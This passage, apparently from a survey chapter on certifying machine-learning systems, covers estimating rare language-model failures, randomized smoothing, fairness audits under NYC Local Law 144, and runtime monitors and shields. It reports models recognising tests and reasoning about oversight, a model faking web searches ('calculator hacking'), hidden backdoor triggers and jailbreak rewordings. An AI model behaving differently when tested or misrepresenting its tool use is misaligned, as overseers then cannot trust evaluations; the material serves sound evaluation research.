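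Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods against known answers. They estimated how often a random input makes a transformer with one to four layers choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion runs, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

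Importance sampling did best overall, but it has to find inputs that trigger the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tried a method without this requirement. It splits the model's internal state on each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which produces 4.3 billion artificial states from 65,536 runs. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, which they may not.

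A follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), points out that importance sampling often returns an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. It proposes a third method that moves towards the rare output in stages. This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could score better because it errs on the high side. An overseer worried about catastrophic failures may therefore prefer the recombination method, even though it is usually less accurate. An estimate of zero should worry that overseer most, since it may only mean that the search failed.

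**Extrapolation** predicts failures beyond those that testers can observe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each of many prompts would produce a harmful answer, then studied how the highest probability rises with the number of prompts. Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts works once in 10⁸ tries, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 will work once in 100 tries, and the best of 100,000 once in 10. A developer could thus predict serious failures after testing 1,000 prompts that all appeared safe.

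Jones and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to the ten most effective prompts in each sample. When they used 900 prompts about dangerous substances to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. Even forecasts this rough are much better than no warning. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts also stop at deployments about 1,000 times larger than the test, and nobody has checked them against billions of real queries.

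**A certificate over a set of prompts** applies the zero-failure rule to prompts that a program generates at random. If 3,000 of these prompts produce no failure, the failure rate on future prompts from the same program is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. This guarantee holds even for a model that can only be reached over the internet, but it is only as useful as the prompts are realistic.

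*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Eshra and colleagues generate random strings of tokens with the help of a second model and look for extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method finds the length or repetitiveness that one answer in ten exceeds, varies the prompts that produced those answers to find more extreme ones, and repeats. Five such steps reach a probability of 1 in 100,000 with far fewer than 100,000 runs. The method needed as few as 200 runs, including on the frontier models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the estimates changed substantially when a different model helped generate the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as how often such answers occur in real use.

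### Randomized smoothing

The bounds discussed so far are averages over many inputs. Randomized smoothing certifies robustness around a single input, as exact verifiers do, but it makes the task much easier by changing the model.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). To classify an image, the smoothed model makes many copies of it and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier labels each copy, and the most common label wins. If the winner's share of the vote is p and all other labels together get 1 − p, then no change shorter than

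> r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 2.33, so r = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The formula comes from the classifier that is easiest to fool. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all classifiers with the same vote, this is one whose answer changes across a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance r from the image, only noise in the direction of the boundary matters, so a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(r/σ). Setting this equal to p gives the formula. If an attacker moves the image by less than r, it stays on the correct side, and more than half of its noisy copies still get the same label. Since no other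 classifier with that vote is easier to fool, the same guarantee holds for all of them.

The argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks far too large for exact verifiers. But it certifies only the noisy vote, so the guarantee does not hold if a developer deploys the original classifier instead to save time.

Voting also takes a lot of computation. Nobody knows p exactly, so the developer has to use a lower bound estimated from a finite number of runs. That bound limits the radius even if every run agrees.

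| Runs, all with the same label | p is at least (99.9% confidence) | Certified radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

A hundred times as many runs increase the radius by only about half. Adding more noise increases it faster but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 kinds of object, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was right on 67 percent of images at a noise level of σ = 0.25 and on 44 percent at σ = 1.

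Later work reduced this loss by removing the noise before classifying the image. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71 percent by cleaning each noisy copy with an image-generating model and passing it to a strong existing classifier. Neither model needed special training, but running both takes more computation per vote.

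The guarantee is weakest against tiny changes spread over the whole image. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by t gives a total length of t × √150,528, or about 388t, so a radius of 1.16 covers changes of only 0.003 to every value, less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For a small CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the same radius covers about five steps. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that a broad family of other noise distributions has the same problem. Smoothing is thus most useful when an attacker can make larger changes to a small part of the input.

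### Inputs that shift

A failure-rate bound holds for the distribution that the testers sampled. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the certified rate. No such limit applies to inputs that the tests left out. If these make up 2 percent of real use and the model fails on all of them, the failure rate is at least 2 percent, no matter how many tests the model passed.

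The same model can have different failure rates for different people because, as Zhao points out, one user may often enter inputs that trigger a fault while another almost never does. A certificate for the average user may therefore greatly understate the failure rate for someone with unusual needs. A lender who wants the same bound for every group of applicants needs a full set of tests for each group.

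The most thorough attempt to test on realistic inputs is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and used another model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

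The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecast direction was correct 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

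Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model. Changes in what users asked mattered less. This is encouraging, since developers can fix their simulations, but the usual confidence formula would not have revealed these errors because it accounts only for random sampling error. Even a very large sample can therefore give a precise estimate of the wrong rate.

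Using real conversations doesn't solve the problem of rare failures either. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Outside auditors also rarely have access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which still seems good enough for a rough independent check.

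### Users who search for failures

A failure rate that is tolerable in ordinary use may offer little protection against attackers, who try to make the model fail and can automate repeated attempts. If a harmful request succeeds once in 10,000 tries, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Attackers can also change their wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite the harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. An attacker who finds such a wording can publish it, and a prompt absent from the tests may then become common within days.

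No fixed distribution describes the prompts of people who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues didn't study such users, and their forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. For deliberate misuse, an overseer would learn more from the time and money skilled attackers need to find a failure than from the average failure rate.

Random testing also can't find a backdoor that a dishonest supplier has hidden well. A trigger of 20 random letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values, so random tests will almost certainly miss it. The certificate for ordinary inputs can therefore be correct while the supplier can still use the trigger to control the model.

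### Models that behave differently when tested

Testing relies on the model responding to a test as it would to any other input. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the records from every group of traditional tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. The model also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76 percent of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations.

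A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better during it, but if it does, thousands of clean results may show only how the model behaves when tested, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Replaying real conversations reduces this risk considerably. In the simulated deployments, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. Replay is harder for agents that edit files or send messages, because the simulation also has to imitate everything the agent can act on.

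### Counting tests honestly

The zero-failure rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A developer who writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times has 3,000 prompts, but if the model handles all versions of a question alike, they count as only 100 tests. Zero failures would then support a failure rate below 3 percent instead of below 0.1 percent.

Testing also needs a judge, human or automated, to recognise each failure. If the judge misses half of the failures at random, the tester needs twice as many tests to make the same claim. If it always misses one kind, such as a subtle error in a medical answer, no number of tests will reveal it. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 will flag about 3,000 in a test of 3 million, and people have to review them all.

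Retesting is probably the easiest way to get a misleading certificate. A model that fails on one in 1,000 inputs has a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the developer draws a new set of tests after each failed attempt, the chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts is 51 percent. The resulting certificate looks the same as one obtained without retesting.

Fixing the failures between attempts is better than trying again with the same model, but it creates a new model that needs new tests. If the developer reuses the old tests, the new model may pass because it has learned their answers. An overseer can prevent this by keeping the tests secret and drawing new ones each time.

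Correcting for repeated attempts requires few additional tests. The overseer can allow a 2.5 percent chance of error on the first attempt and halve it on each later attempt, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the first attempt then needs about 3,700 tests without a failure, and each later attempt needs about 700 more than the one before. This works only if the overseer knows about every attempt, so developers should have to register each one before they begin testing.

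## Certifying fairness

Whether sampling can certify that a lending model is fair depends on what the overseer means by "fair". Three kinds of requirement are common.

| Requirement | What it demands of the lender | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Group fairness | Men and women have similar approval rates, or similar error rates | About averages, so sampling can settle it |
| Similar treatment | Two applicants who differ only slightly get the same decision | About every pair of similar applicants |
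| Counterfactual fairness | An applicant would have got the same decision if a protected attribute, such as sex or race, had been different | About every applicant |

Sampling can show that changing the sex on an application rarely changes the decision. If the decision stays the same for all 3,000 randomly sampled applications, then by the zero-failure rule the rate of changed decisions is below 1 in 1,000. Sampling can't show that the decision never changes, and determining whether this is true for a ReLU network is coNP-complete.

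A model can fully satisfy one fairness requirement while violating another. Suppose half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants earn more than $40,000. If a model approves the men who earn more than that and the women who don't, it approves half of each group, but changing any applicant's sex reverses the decision. A model that approves everyone who earns more than $40,000, regardless of sex, never changes its decision when an applicant's sex is changed. But if 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women earn more than that, it approves women at only two-thirds the rate of men.

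Even the two versions of group fairness can conflict. If 80 percent of male applicants and 60 percent of female applicants would repay, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would make no errors about either group but would approve women at 75 percent of the men's rate.

Requiring similar treatment for similar people is stricter than it sounds. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) gives a version in which two people of different race or sex still count as similar if, for example, their ages differ by up to five years. Any model whose yes-or-no decisions depend on age will fail this test. It must give different decisions to some two people within five years of each other. Changing the sex of one of them either changes that person's decision, which is a violation, or leaves a man and a woman of similar age with different decisions, which is also a violation. Wurm describes the original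 definition, by Dwork and colleagues, as a limit on how quickly the output may change as people become less alike. Such a limit suits a score better than a yes-or-no decision.

Counterfactual fairness also has an easy and a hard version. The easy version changes a single field on the form, and a lender can satisfy it without a verifier by leaving that field out of the model. The hard version also changes whatever else would have been different. A woman who had been born a man might have had a higher salary and a longer credit history, so checking this version requires a causal account of how sex affects both, which nobody can get from the network's weights. The verifiers described below check the easy version, which their developers usually call "individual fairness".

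### The four-fifths rule and small groups

The best-known test of group fairness in the United States is the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an invented example of a tool that screens job applicants. The table shows three of the example's 14 groups, with 95 percent confidence intervals added.

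| Group | Applicants | Selected | Rate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 | – |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 | 0.44 to 1.40 |

The standard interval for a ratio works on its logarithm. For the 17 women, the standard error of the logarithm is

> √(1/7 − 1/17 + 1/215 − 1/412) ≈ 0.29,

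so the interval runs from 0.79 × e^(−1.96 × 0.29) to 0.79 × e^(1.96 × 0.29). It includes severe discrimination and a substantial advantage, so the data settle nothing. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90.

The four-fifths rule flags the group with the weaker evidence of a disparity. The women's ratio of 0.79 fails, although it could easily be due to chance, while the Black men's ratio of 0.81 passes, although its interval lies entirely below 1, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. Neither interval shows whether the true ratio is below 0.8. Showing that a ratio is below 0.8 takes a lot of data even when the disparity is large. If the true ratio were 0.7 and white men's rate were 52 percent, an auditor would typically need about 380 people from the smaller group, and far more white men, for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

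Using white men as the benchmark because they had the highest rate adds a further bias. The highest of 14 groups' rates is probably high partly because of luck, so every other group looks slightly worse than it is.

### Too many subgroups to check

Comparing acceptance rates between men and women, and between Black and white applicants, can miss discrimination. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women.

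An auditor could add the four combinations, but the list grows quickly with the number of attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, a subgroup's definition can fix each one at "yes", fix it at "no" or leave it out, which gives 3²⁰ subgroups, about 3.5 billion. With 40 attributes there are 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹.

Surprisingly, the shortage is not mainly one of data. For each subgroup, the auditor wants to know what share of all applicants both belong to it and get refused. Hoeffding's inequality says that with n random records, the estimate of one such share is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For K subgroups, the chance that any estimate is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the K separate chances (the union bound). Keeping that sum below 5 percent requires

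> n ≥ ln(40K)/(2ε²).

K appears only inside a logarithm, so n grows slowly as K increases. The last column below is calculated for a computer that goes through every record for every subgroup, at a billion records per second.

| Subgroups | Records for an error of 0.01 | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | under a second |
| 3.5 billion (20 attributes) | 130,000 | 5 days |
| 10¹⁹ (40 attributes) | 240,000 | 90 million years |

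An error of 0.01 is small for a large subgroup and useless for a tiny one. If a subgroup makes up 10 percent of applicants, an error of 0.01 in its share of refusals is an error of about ten percentage points in its own refusal rate. For a subgroup of 1 percent, the estimate says almost nothing. Kearns and colleagues therefore weight each disparity by the size of the subgroup. A classifier passes at level γ if, for every subgroup,

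> (share of the population) × (difference from the overall acceptance rate) ≤ γ.

With γ = 0.01, the lender may treat a subgroup making up 5 percent of applicants up to 20 percentage points worse than average, and may refuse everyone in a subgroup making up 1 percent. Some such allowance is unavoidable with limited data, but it gives small minorities the least protection.

The auditor also has to limit which subgroups count. Any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people for whom its predictions are wrong, so every imperfect model would fail a test that required fairness to all possible groups.

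### Auditing is as hard as learning

Kearns and colleagues prove that an auditor trying to find the worst-treated subgroup without checking them all faces essentially the same problem as weak agnostic learning. In weak agnostic learning, a program must find a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance, even though no available rule predicts them perfectly.

Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants, but only 20 of the 100 in some subgroup. A rule that predicts "refused" for everyone in the subgroup and "approved" for everyone else is right about 80 people inside the subgroup and 480 outside it, or 56 percent of the total, while guessing would get 50 percent. So a badly treated subgroup gives a rule that predicts the lender's decisions from protected attributes better than guessing. Conversely, if such a rule beats guessing, the people it singles out, or everyone else, must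 have an unusual approval rate.

Learning theorists had already shown that, under standard assumptions, weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for simple rules such as "female and over 60 and disabled". Auditing is therefore intractable in the same sense, both for subgroups defined by such rules and for those defined by a weighted sum of attributes.

The equivalence is also useful in practice, because it applies to each dataset separately. Logistic regression and similar methods often learn good rules on real data despite the worst-case results, and wherever they do, they also work for auditing. The auditor trains an ordinary learning program to predict the lender's decisions from protected attributes, then examines the subgroup it finds. The auditor needs only the attributes and the decisions, plus the true outcomes if the audit compares error rates. The model's weights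 and other inputs, which a lender may regard as trade secrets, aren't needed.

Kearns and colleagues used fast linear regression in this way on a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. They alternated between an auditor that looked for the worst-treated subgroup and a learner that adjusted the classifier in response. The resulting classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across the subgroups and were still accurate enough to be useful. Disparities between such subgroups also seem to be common. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports later experiments in which standard fairness methods often equalised rates for single attributes but left substantial disparities for combinations of them.

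If a heuristic auditor finds a mistreated subgroup, anyone can check the finding on fresh data, which are needed because the worst of 3.5 billion subgroups will look bad in any one sample. If the auditor finds nothing, the lender may be fair or the learning program may have failed, so this result is closer to "unknown" than to "holds".

### Verifiers built for fairness

Researchers have built verifiers for averages as well as for individual decisions. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) introduces FairSquare, which proves group fairness without sampling applicants. It fills the space of possible applicants with boxes in which the decision is known and weights each box by how likely applicants are to fall in it. The boxes give upper and lower bounds on the ratio between two groups' rates, and the tool adds boxes until the bounds are tight enough to determine whether the model is fair. The proof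 depends on the assumed distribution of applicants, so it may not apply to the real applicants if that assumption is wrong.

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VeriFair, which replaces the boxes with random samples. Its confidence intervals stay valid however often the tool checks the results, so it can stop as soon as the answer is clear. The verdict may be wrong, with a probability that the user can set extremely low. Accepting this chance of error let VeriFair handle a network more than 100,000 times as large as any that earlier tools had verified. VeriFair still takes a very long time when the ratio is very close to the threshold, and it might never reach a verdict when the ratio is exactly at the threshold.

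Checking that changing a protected attribute never changes a decision is much harder. Biswas and Rajan gave a standard logic solver 30 hours for each of 25 small networks, the largest with 318 units, and it settled one. Their verifier, Fairify, divides the possible applicants into boxes, removes the units that are always off within a box, and passes the smaller network to the solver. The 19 violations and 6 unknowns mentioned earlier came from runs of 30 minutes per network. With an hour per network and smaller boxes, Fairify found violations in three of the six unknowns.

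Since nearly every network fails somewhere, it may be more useful to ask how often it fails. One credit network had violations in only 2 of its 201 boxes, and Fairify proved the other 199 fair. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) expresses the frequency of failures as a percentage. The tool bounds the network's output separately for each value of the protected attribute and splits a box further only if the bounds don't settle it. It found counterexamples in all 32 networks tested, usually within a minute. These are four of them.

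| Network's task | Inputs | Hidden units | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 13 | 128 | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% |
| Credit risk (age) | 20 | 50 | 32.7% | 0% | 67.3% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 16 | 32 | 96.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Reoffending (race) | 6 | 10,000 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |

The largest network was among the easiest, probably because it has only six inputs to divide. FairQuant counts a region as unfair only if changing the attribute alters the decision for everyone in it, so a network with a zero under "proved unfair" can still have violations. FairQuant found 71,012 counterexamples in the income network, for example.

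A certificate of "97.6 percent fair" is easy to misread because the percentage gives every possible combination of inputs equal weight, while real people cluster in a few of them. The credit dataset has 1,000 real applicants and more than 435 trillion possible ones. Fairify found one counterexample involving a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. A lender may never meet such a person, but the 2 percent of inputs left undecided for another model could include most of the lender's customers. FairQuant can weight inputs by a realistic distribution instead, and an overseer should insist on this.

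Developers can also aim for fairness from the start. Zhang and Sun begin training from a network that Fairify has already proved fair for every possible input. These starting networks are quick to verify but less accurate, so training has to improve accuracy while keeping the network fair.

### Bias in language models

No verifier of this kind works on a large language model, so certificates of bias rely on sampling. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) send a model a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. They put the same randomly generated text in front of each prompt and use an automated detector to compare the answers for bias. After 50 random draws, they compute a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability that the set of answers is unbiased.

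The best possible result, 50 unbiased sets out of 50, gives an interval from 0.93 to 1, so a model that shows bias 7 percent of the time could receive the best certificate. The method can still expose serious problems. On prompts about professions, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8 percent of the time when the researchers added no text. When they added text meant to undermine its safety training, its average interval fell to between 0.80 and 0.96. The average interval for Mistral-7B, a smaller model, fell to between 0.22 and 0.42. These models are now old, so their scores matter less than the method.

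The detector is the weakest part, since it agreed with human judgments in only 76 percent of cases on these prompts, and the interval doesn't account for its errors. Models can also pass by refusing to answer about any group, which is even-handed but not very helpful to the user. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did this.

*Compared to What?* (2026) raises a more basic objection to tests that swap one group for another. Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a prompt but keeps its meaning. Suppose swapping a man's name for a woman's changes 8 percent of a model's loan recommendations. If paraphrasing the prompt changes 7 percent, the 8 percent is weak evidence that the model responds to sex. An auditor should therefore measure both rates and check whether the changes consistently favour one group. An applicant whose loan depends on how the prompt is worded still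 has reason to complain, but about unreliability more than discrimination.

### Fairness over time

A model that was fair last year may not be fair now if the lender has retrained it or different people are applying. A monitor can recompute the groups' approval rates as decisions come in, but it has the same shortage of data as a single audit.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender each month, 100 of them from a smaller group. An update then lowers that group's approval rate from 50 to 35 percent while everyone else's stays at 50, so the ratio of the two rates falls to 0.7. Even a monitor that used only decisions made after the update would typically need about four months of data before a 95 percent interval for the ratio fell entirely below 0.8. By then, the lender would have refused about 60 people whom the old version would have approved.

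In practice, detection takes longer. A monitor that checks every month has many chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs wider intervals that allow for repeated checks, like VeriFair's. Detection time also depends on how many months of decisions each check covers. Four months after the update, the ratio over the past 12 months would still be 0.90, because eight months of fair decisions would hide most of the change.

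Error rates are even harder to monitor. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion unless the tool has had a "bias audit" within the past year. Bias could mean any of the properties above, most of which nobody can check reliably. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to define bias as something an auditor could compute, and the calculation its rule requires involves little more than division.

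The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories and each of the 14 combinations, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish the results and notify candidates. The auditor can't have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

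The combinations are a real improvement on checking race and sex separately, and publication gives outsiders something to examine. But the rule leaves out a great deal:

- It sets no pass mark. One of its own examples, a tool that scores "culture fit", has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and nothing in the rule would stop an employer from using it. Other discrimination laws still apply.
- It doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't ask whether the tool selects people who can do the job.
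- An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, although its size and rate must still appear. In the screening example, this could remove three of the 14 groups, including the one with the lowest ratio.
- Employers may rely on data pooled from several companies, which can hide a disparity at one of them.

Using the median can also hide a disparity. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 10 percent, and that group includes 15 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women, the ratio that matters to candidates, women's interview rate to men's, is 0.33.

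Some of these limits are sensible responses to small samples, and a simple calculation that every employer carries out may do more good than one too sophisticated for any of them. But the rule doesn't require confidence intervals, which would take almost no work to calculate. It calls for test data when there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but doesn't define that phrase.

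Enforcement has been weak even for this modest requirement. The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that it was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the city had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports from the Comptroller's audit that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. It also reports that the city received two complaints in two years and that its staff correctly routed only 3 of 12 test calls.

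The small number of complaints is unsurprising, because candidates who don't know that a tool rejected them have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would increase the number of published ratios without changing what they measure.

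### Is the audited model the deployed one?

An audit can't establish that the model a company uses is fair if the company shows the auditor a different one. The models can also differ for innocent reasons, such as an update the week after the audit. New York's rule reduces the risk by requiring audits to use records from real use when enough exist, but the employer or vendor supplies those records and could alter them or leave some out.

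Cryptography can partly solve this problem. Before the audit, the company publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights and a secret random number. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the company can't later find different weights that match it. The auditor then examines the committed model. With each later decision, the company includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produces that decision from that application. The applicant or a regulator can check the proof with a short program. The company can also prove in this way that the committed model passed a fairness test, so the auditor doesn't need to see the weights.

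Producing such proofs takes far more computation than running the model. That may be practical for a small credit model that makes a few thousand decisions a day, but it is a serious obstacle for a large language model. Spot checks take less computation, if the company trusts an auditor with a copy of the weights. The auditor collects decisions directly from applicants and reruns the committed model on their applications. If 1 percent of decisions differ from what that model would have given, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. The auditor has to allow for rounding differences, which may occasionally change an honest company's decision on an applicant right at the threshold.

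Neither method covers what happens outside the model. The company could change an applicant's data before the model receives it. Applicants can detect this if they receive a copy of the data the proof refers to. The company could also let a manager overrule the model's result for some applicants and not others. Detecting this requires comparing the model's outputs with the loans the company actually made.

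## Monitoring the system while it runs

An auditor can rerun a lender's model on one application without knowing how the model treats anyone else. Monitoring checks each decision this way, preferably before it takes effect. It checks only the current input, output or action, so it avoids the hard problem of determining whether a property holds for all of them.

Checking a single case can take far less computation than proving a property for all inputs. A proof about an aircraft network may have to account for up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, but checking one piece of advice only requires comparing five scores. Checking whether a model would treat one applicant differently if she were a man takes two runs of the model, even though the same question about all applicants is coNP-complete. The model may still have counterexamples, and monitoring is meant to stop them from causing harm when they come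 up. This requires a safer fallback behaviour that the system can switch to in time.

### From observation to fallback

Suppose a car with a learned controller is heading for an obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The monitor repeats the following loop.

1. Every tenth of a second, it reads the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle.
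2. It calculates whether the car could still stop if the controller kept control until the next reading. Braking takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. The car covers 2 more metres before the next reading and another 2 while the brakes engage, so the limit is 44 metres.
3. If the distance is below the limit, it raises an alarm.
4. It takes control away from the controller and applies the brakes.

None of these steps involves the controller's weights, so the controller can be any size. But the monitor has to act well before anything visibly goes wrong, and each extra second the check takes adds 20 metres to the limit.

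The calculation also depends on the brakes. If worn brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, stopping takes 50 metres, and a monitor that still uses the old limit lets the car hit the obstacle at about 30 kilometres per hour. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes simulations of this problem. With outdated assumptions, collisions occurred mainly when the braking force was low or the vehicle was heavy. Updating the assumptions eliminated the collisions, though the monitor then intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

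### The Simplex architecture

Full braking is a crude way to drive, but engineers can prove that it works, and they usually can't prove that a learned controller does. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, from 2001, is a general design that combines a complex controller with a simple one that has a safety proof. The complex controller normally runs the system, and the simple one takes over when the complex one is about to bring the system into a state from which the simple one couldn't rescue it. Crenshaw (2008) describes the resulting system as having the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

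The design also works for ordinary software. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that it doesn't trust. A monitor can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If either check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the monitor runs a slow, proven program instead. For 1,000 items, checking the order takes 999 comparisons, while a simple sorting method such as bubble sort may need about 500,000. The final output is always correct, and users wait only when the fast program fails.

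*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, a NASA publication, gives a machine-checked version of the general safety argument. It treats a learned controller as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's weights.

In the traditional design, the simple controller stays in control permanently after a switch, so one alarm can mean poor performance for the rest of the mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes this problem and proposes returning control to the network when it is safe to do so, and retraining the network on what went wrong.

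Sometimes even the fallback need not be proven safe in advance. In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), an unproven backup controller supplies a plan for staying safe after each new action. The monitor simulates the action followed by the plan. If the simulation is safe, the system carries out the action and keeps the plan in reserve. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, this method prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control occasionally gave unsafe commands.

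### Shields for learned controllers

Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. A monitor for such a controller is usually called a shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to add one. The shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the controller choose freely and replace unsafe choices.

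To find the safe actions, engineers describe the world as a set of states and mark the unsafe ones, such as a drone hitting a building. They then mark every state from which the wind could carry the drone into a marked state no matter what the drone does, and repeat until there are no more states to mark. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

Checking only one step ahead isn't enough to keep a system safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a controller that must keep a water tank from running dry or overflowing, but has to wait three steps after each turn of the inflow valve before turning it again. Suppose the tank can lose up to a litre per step while the valve is closed. Closing the valve with two litres left leaves at least one litre at the next step, but the tank may be empty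 before the valve can reopen.

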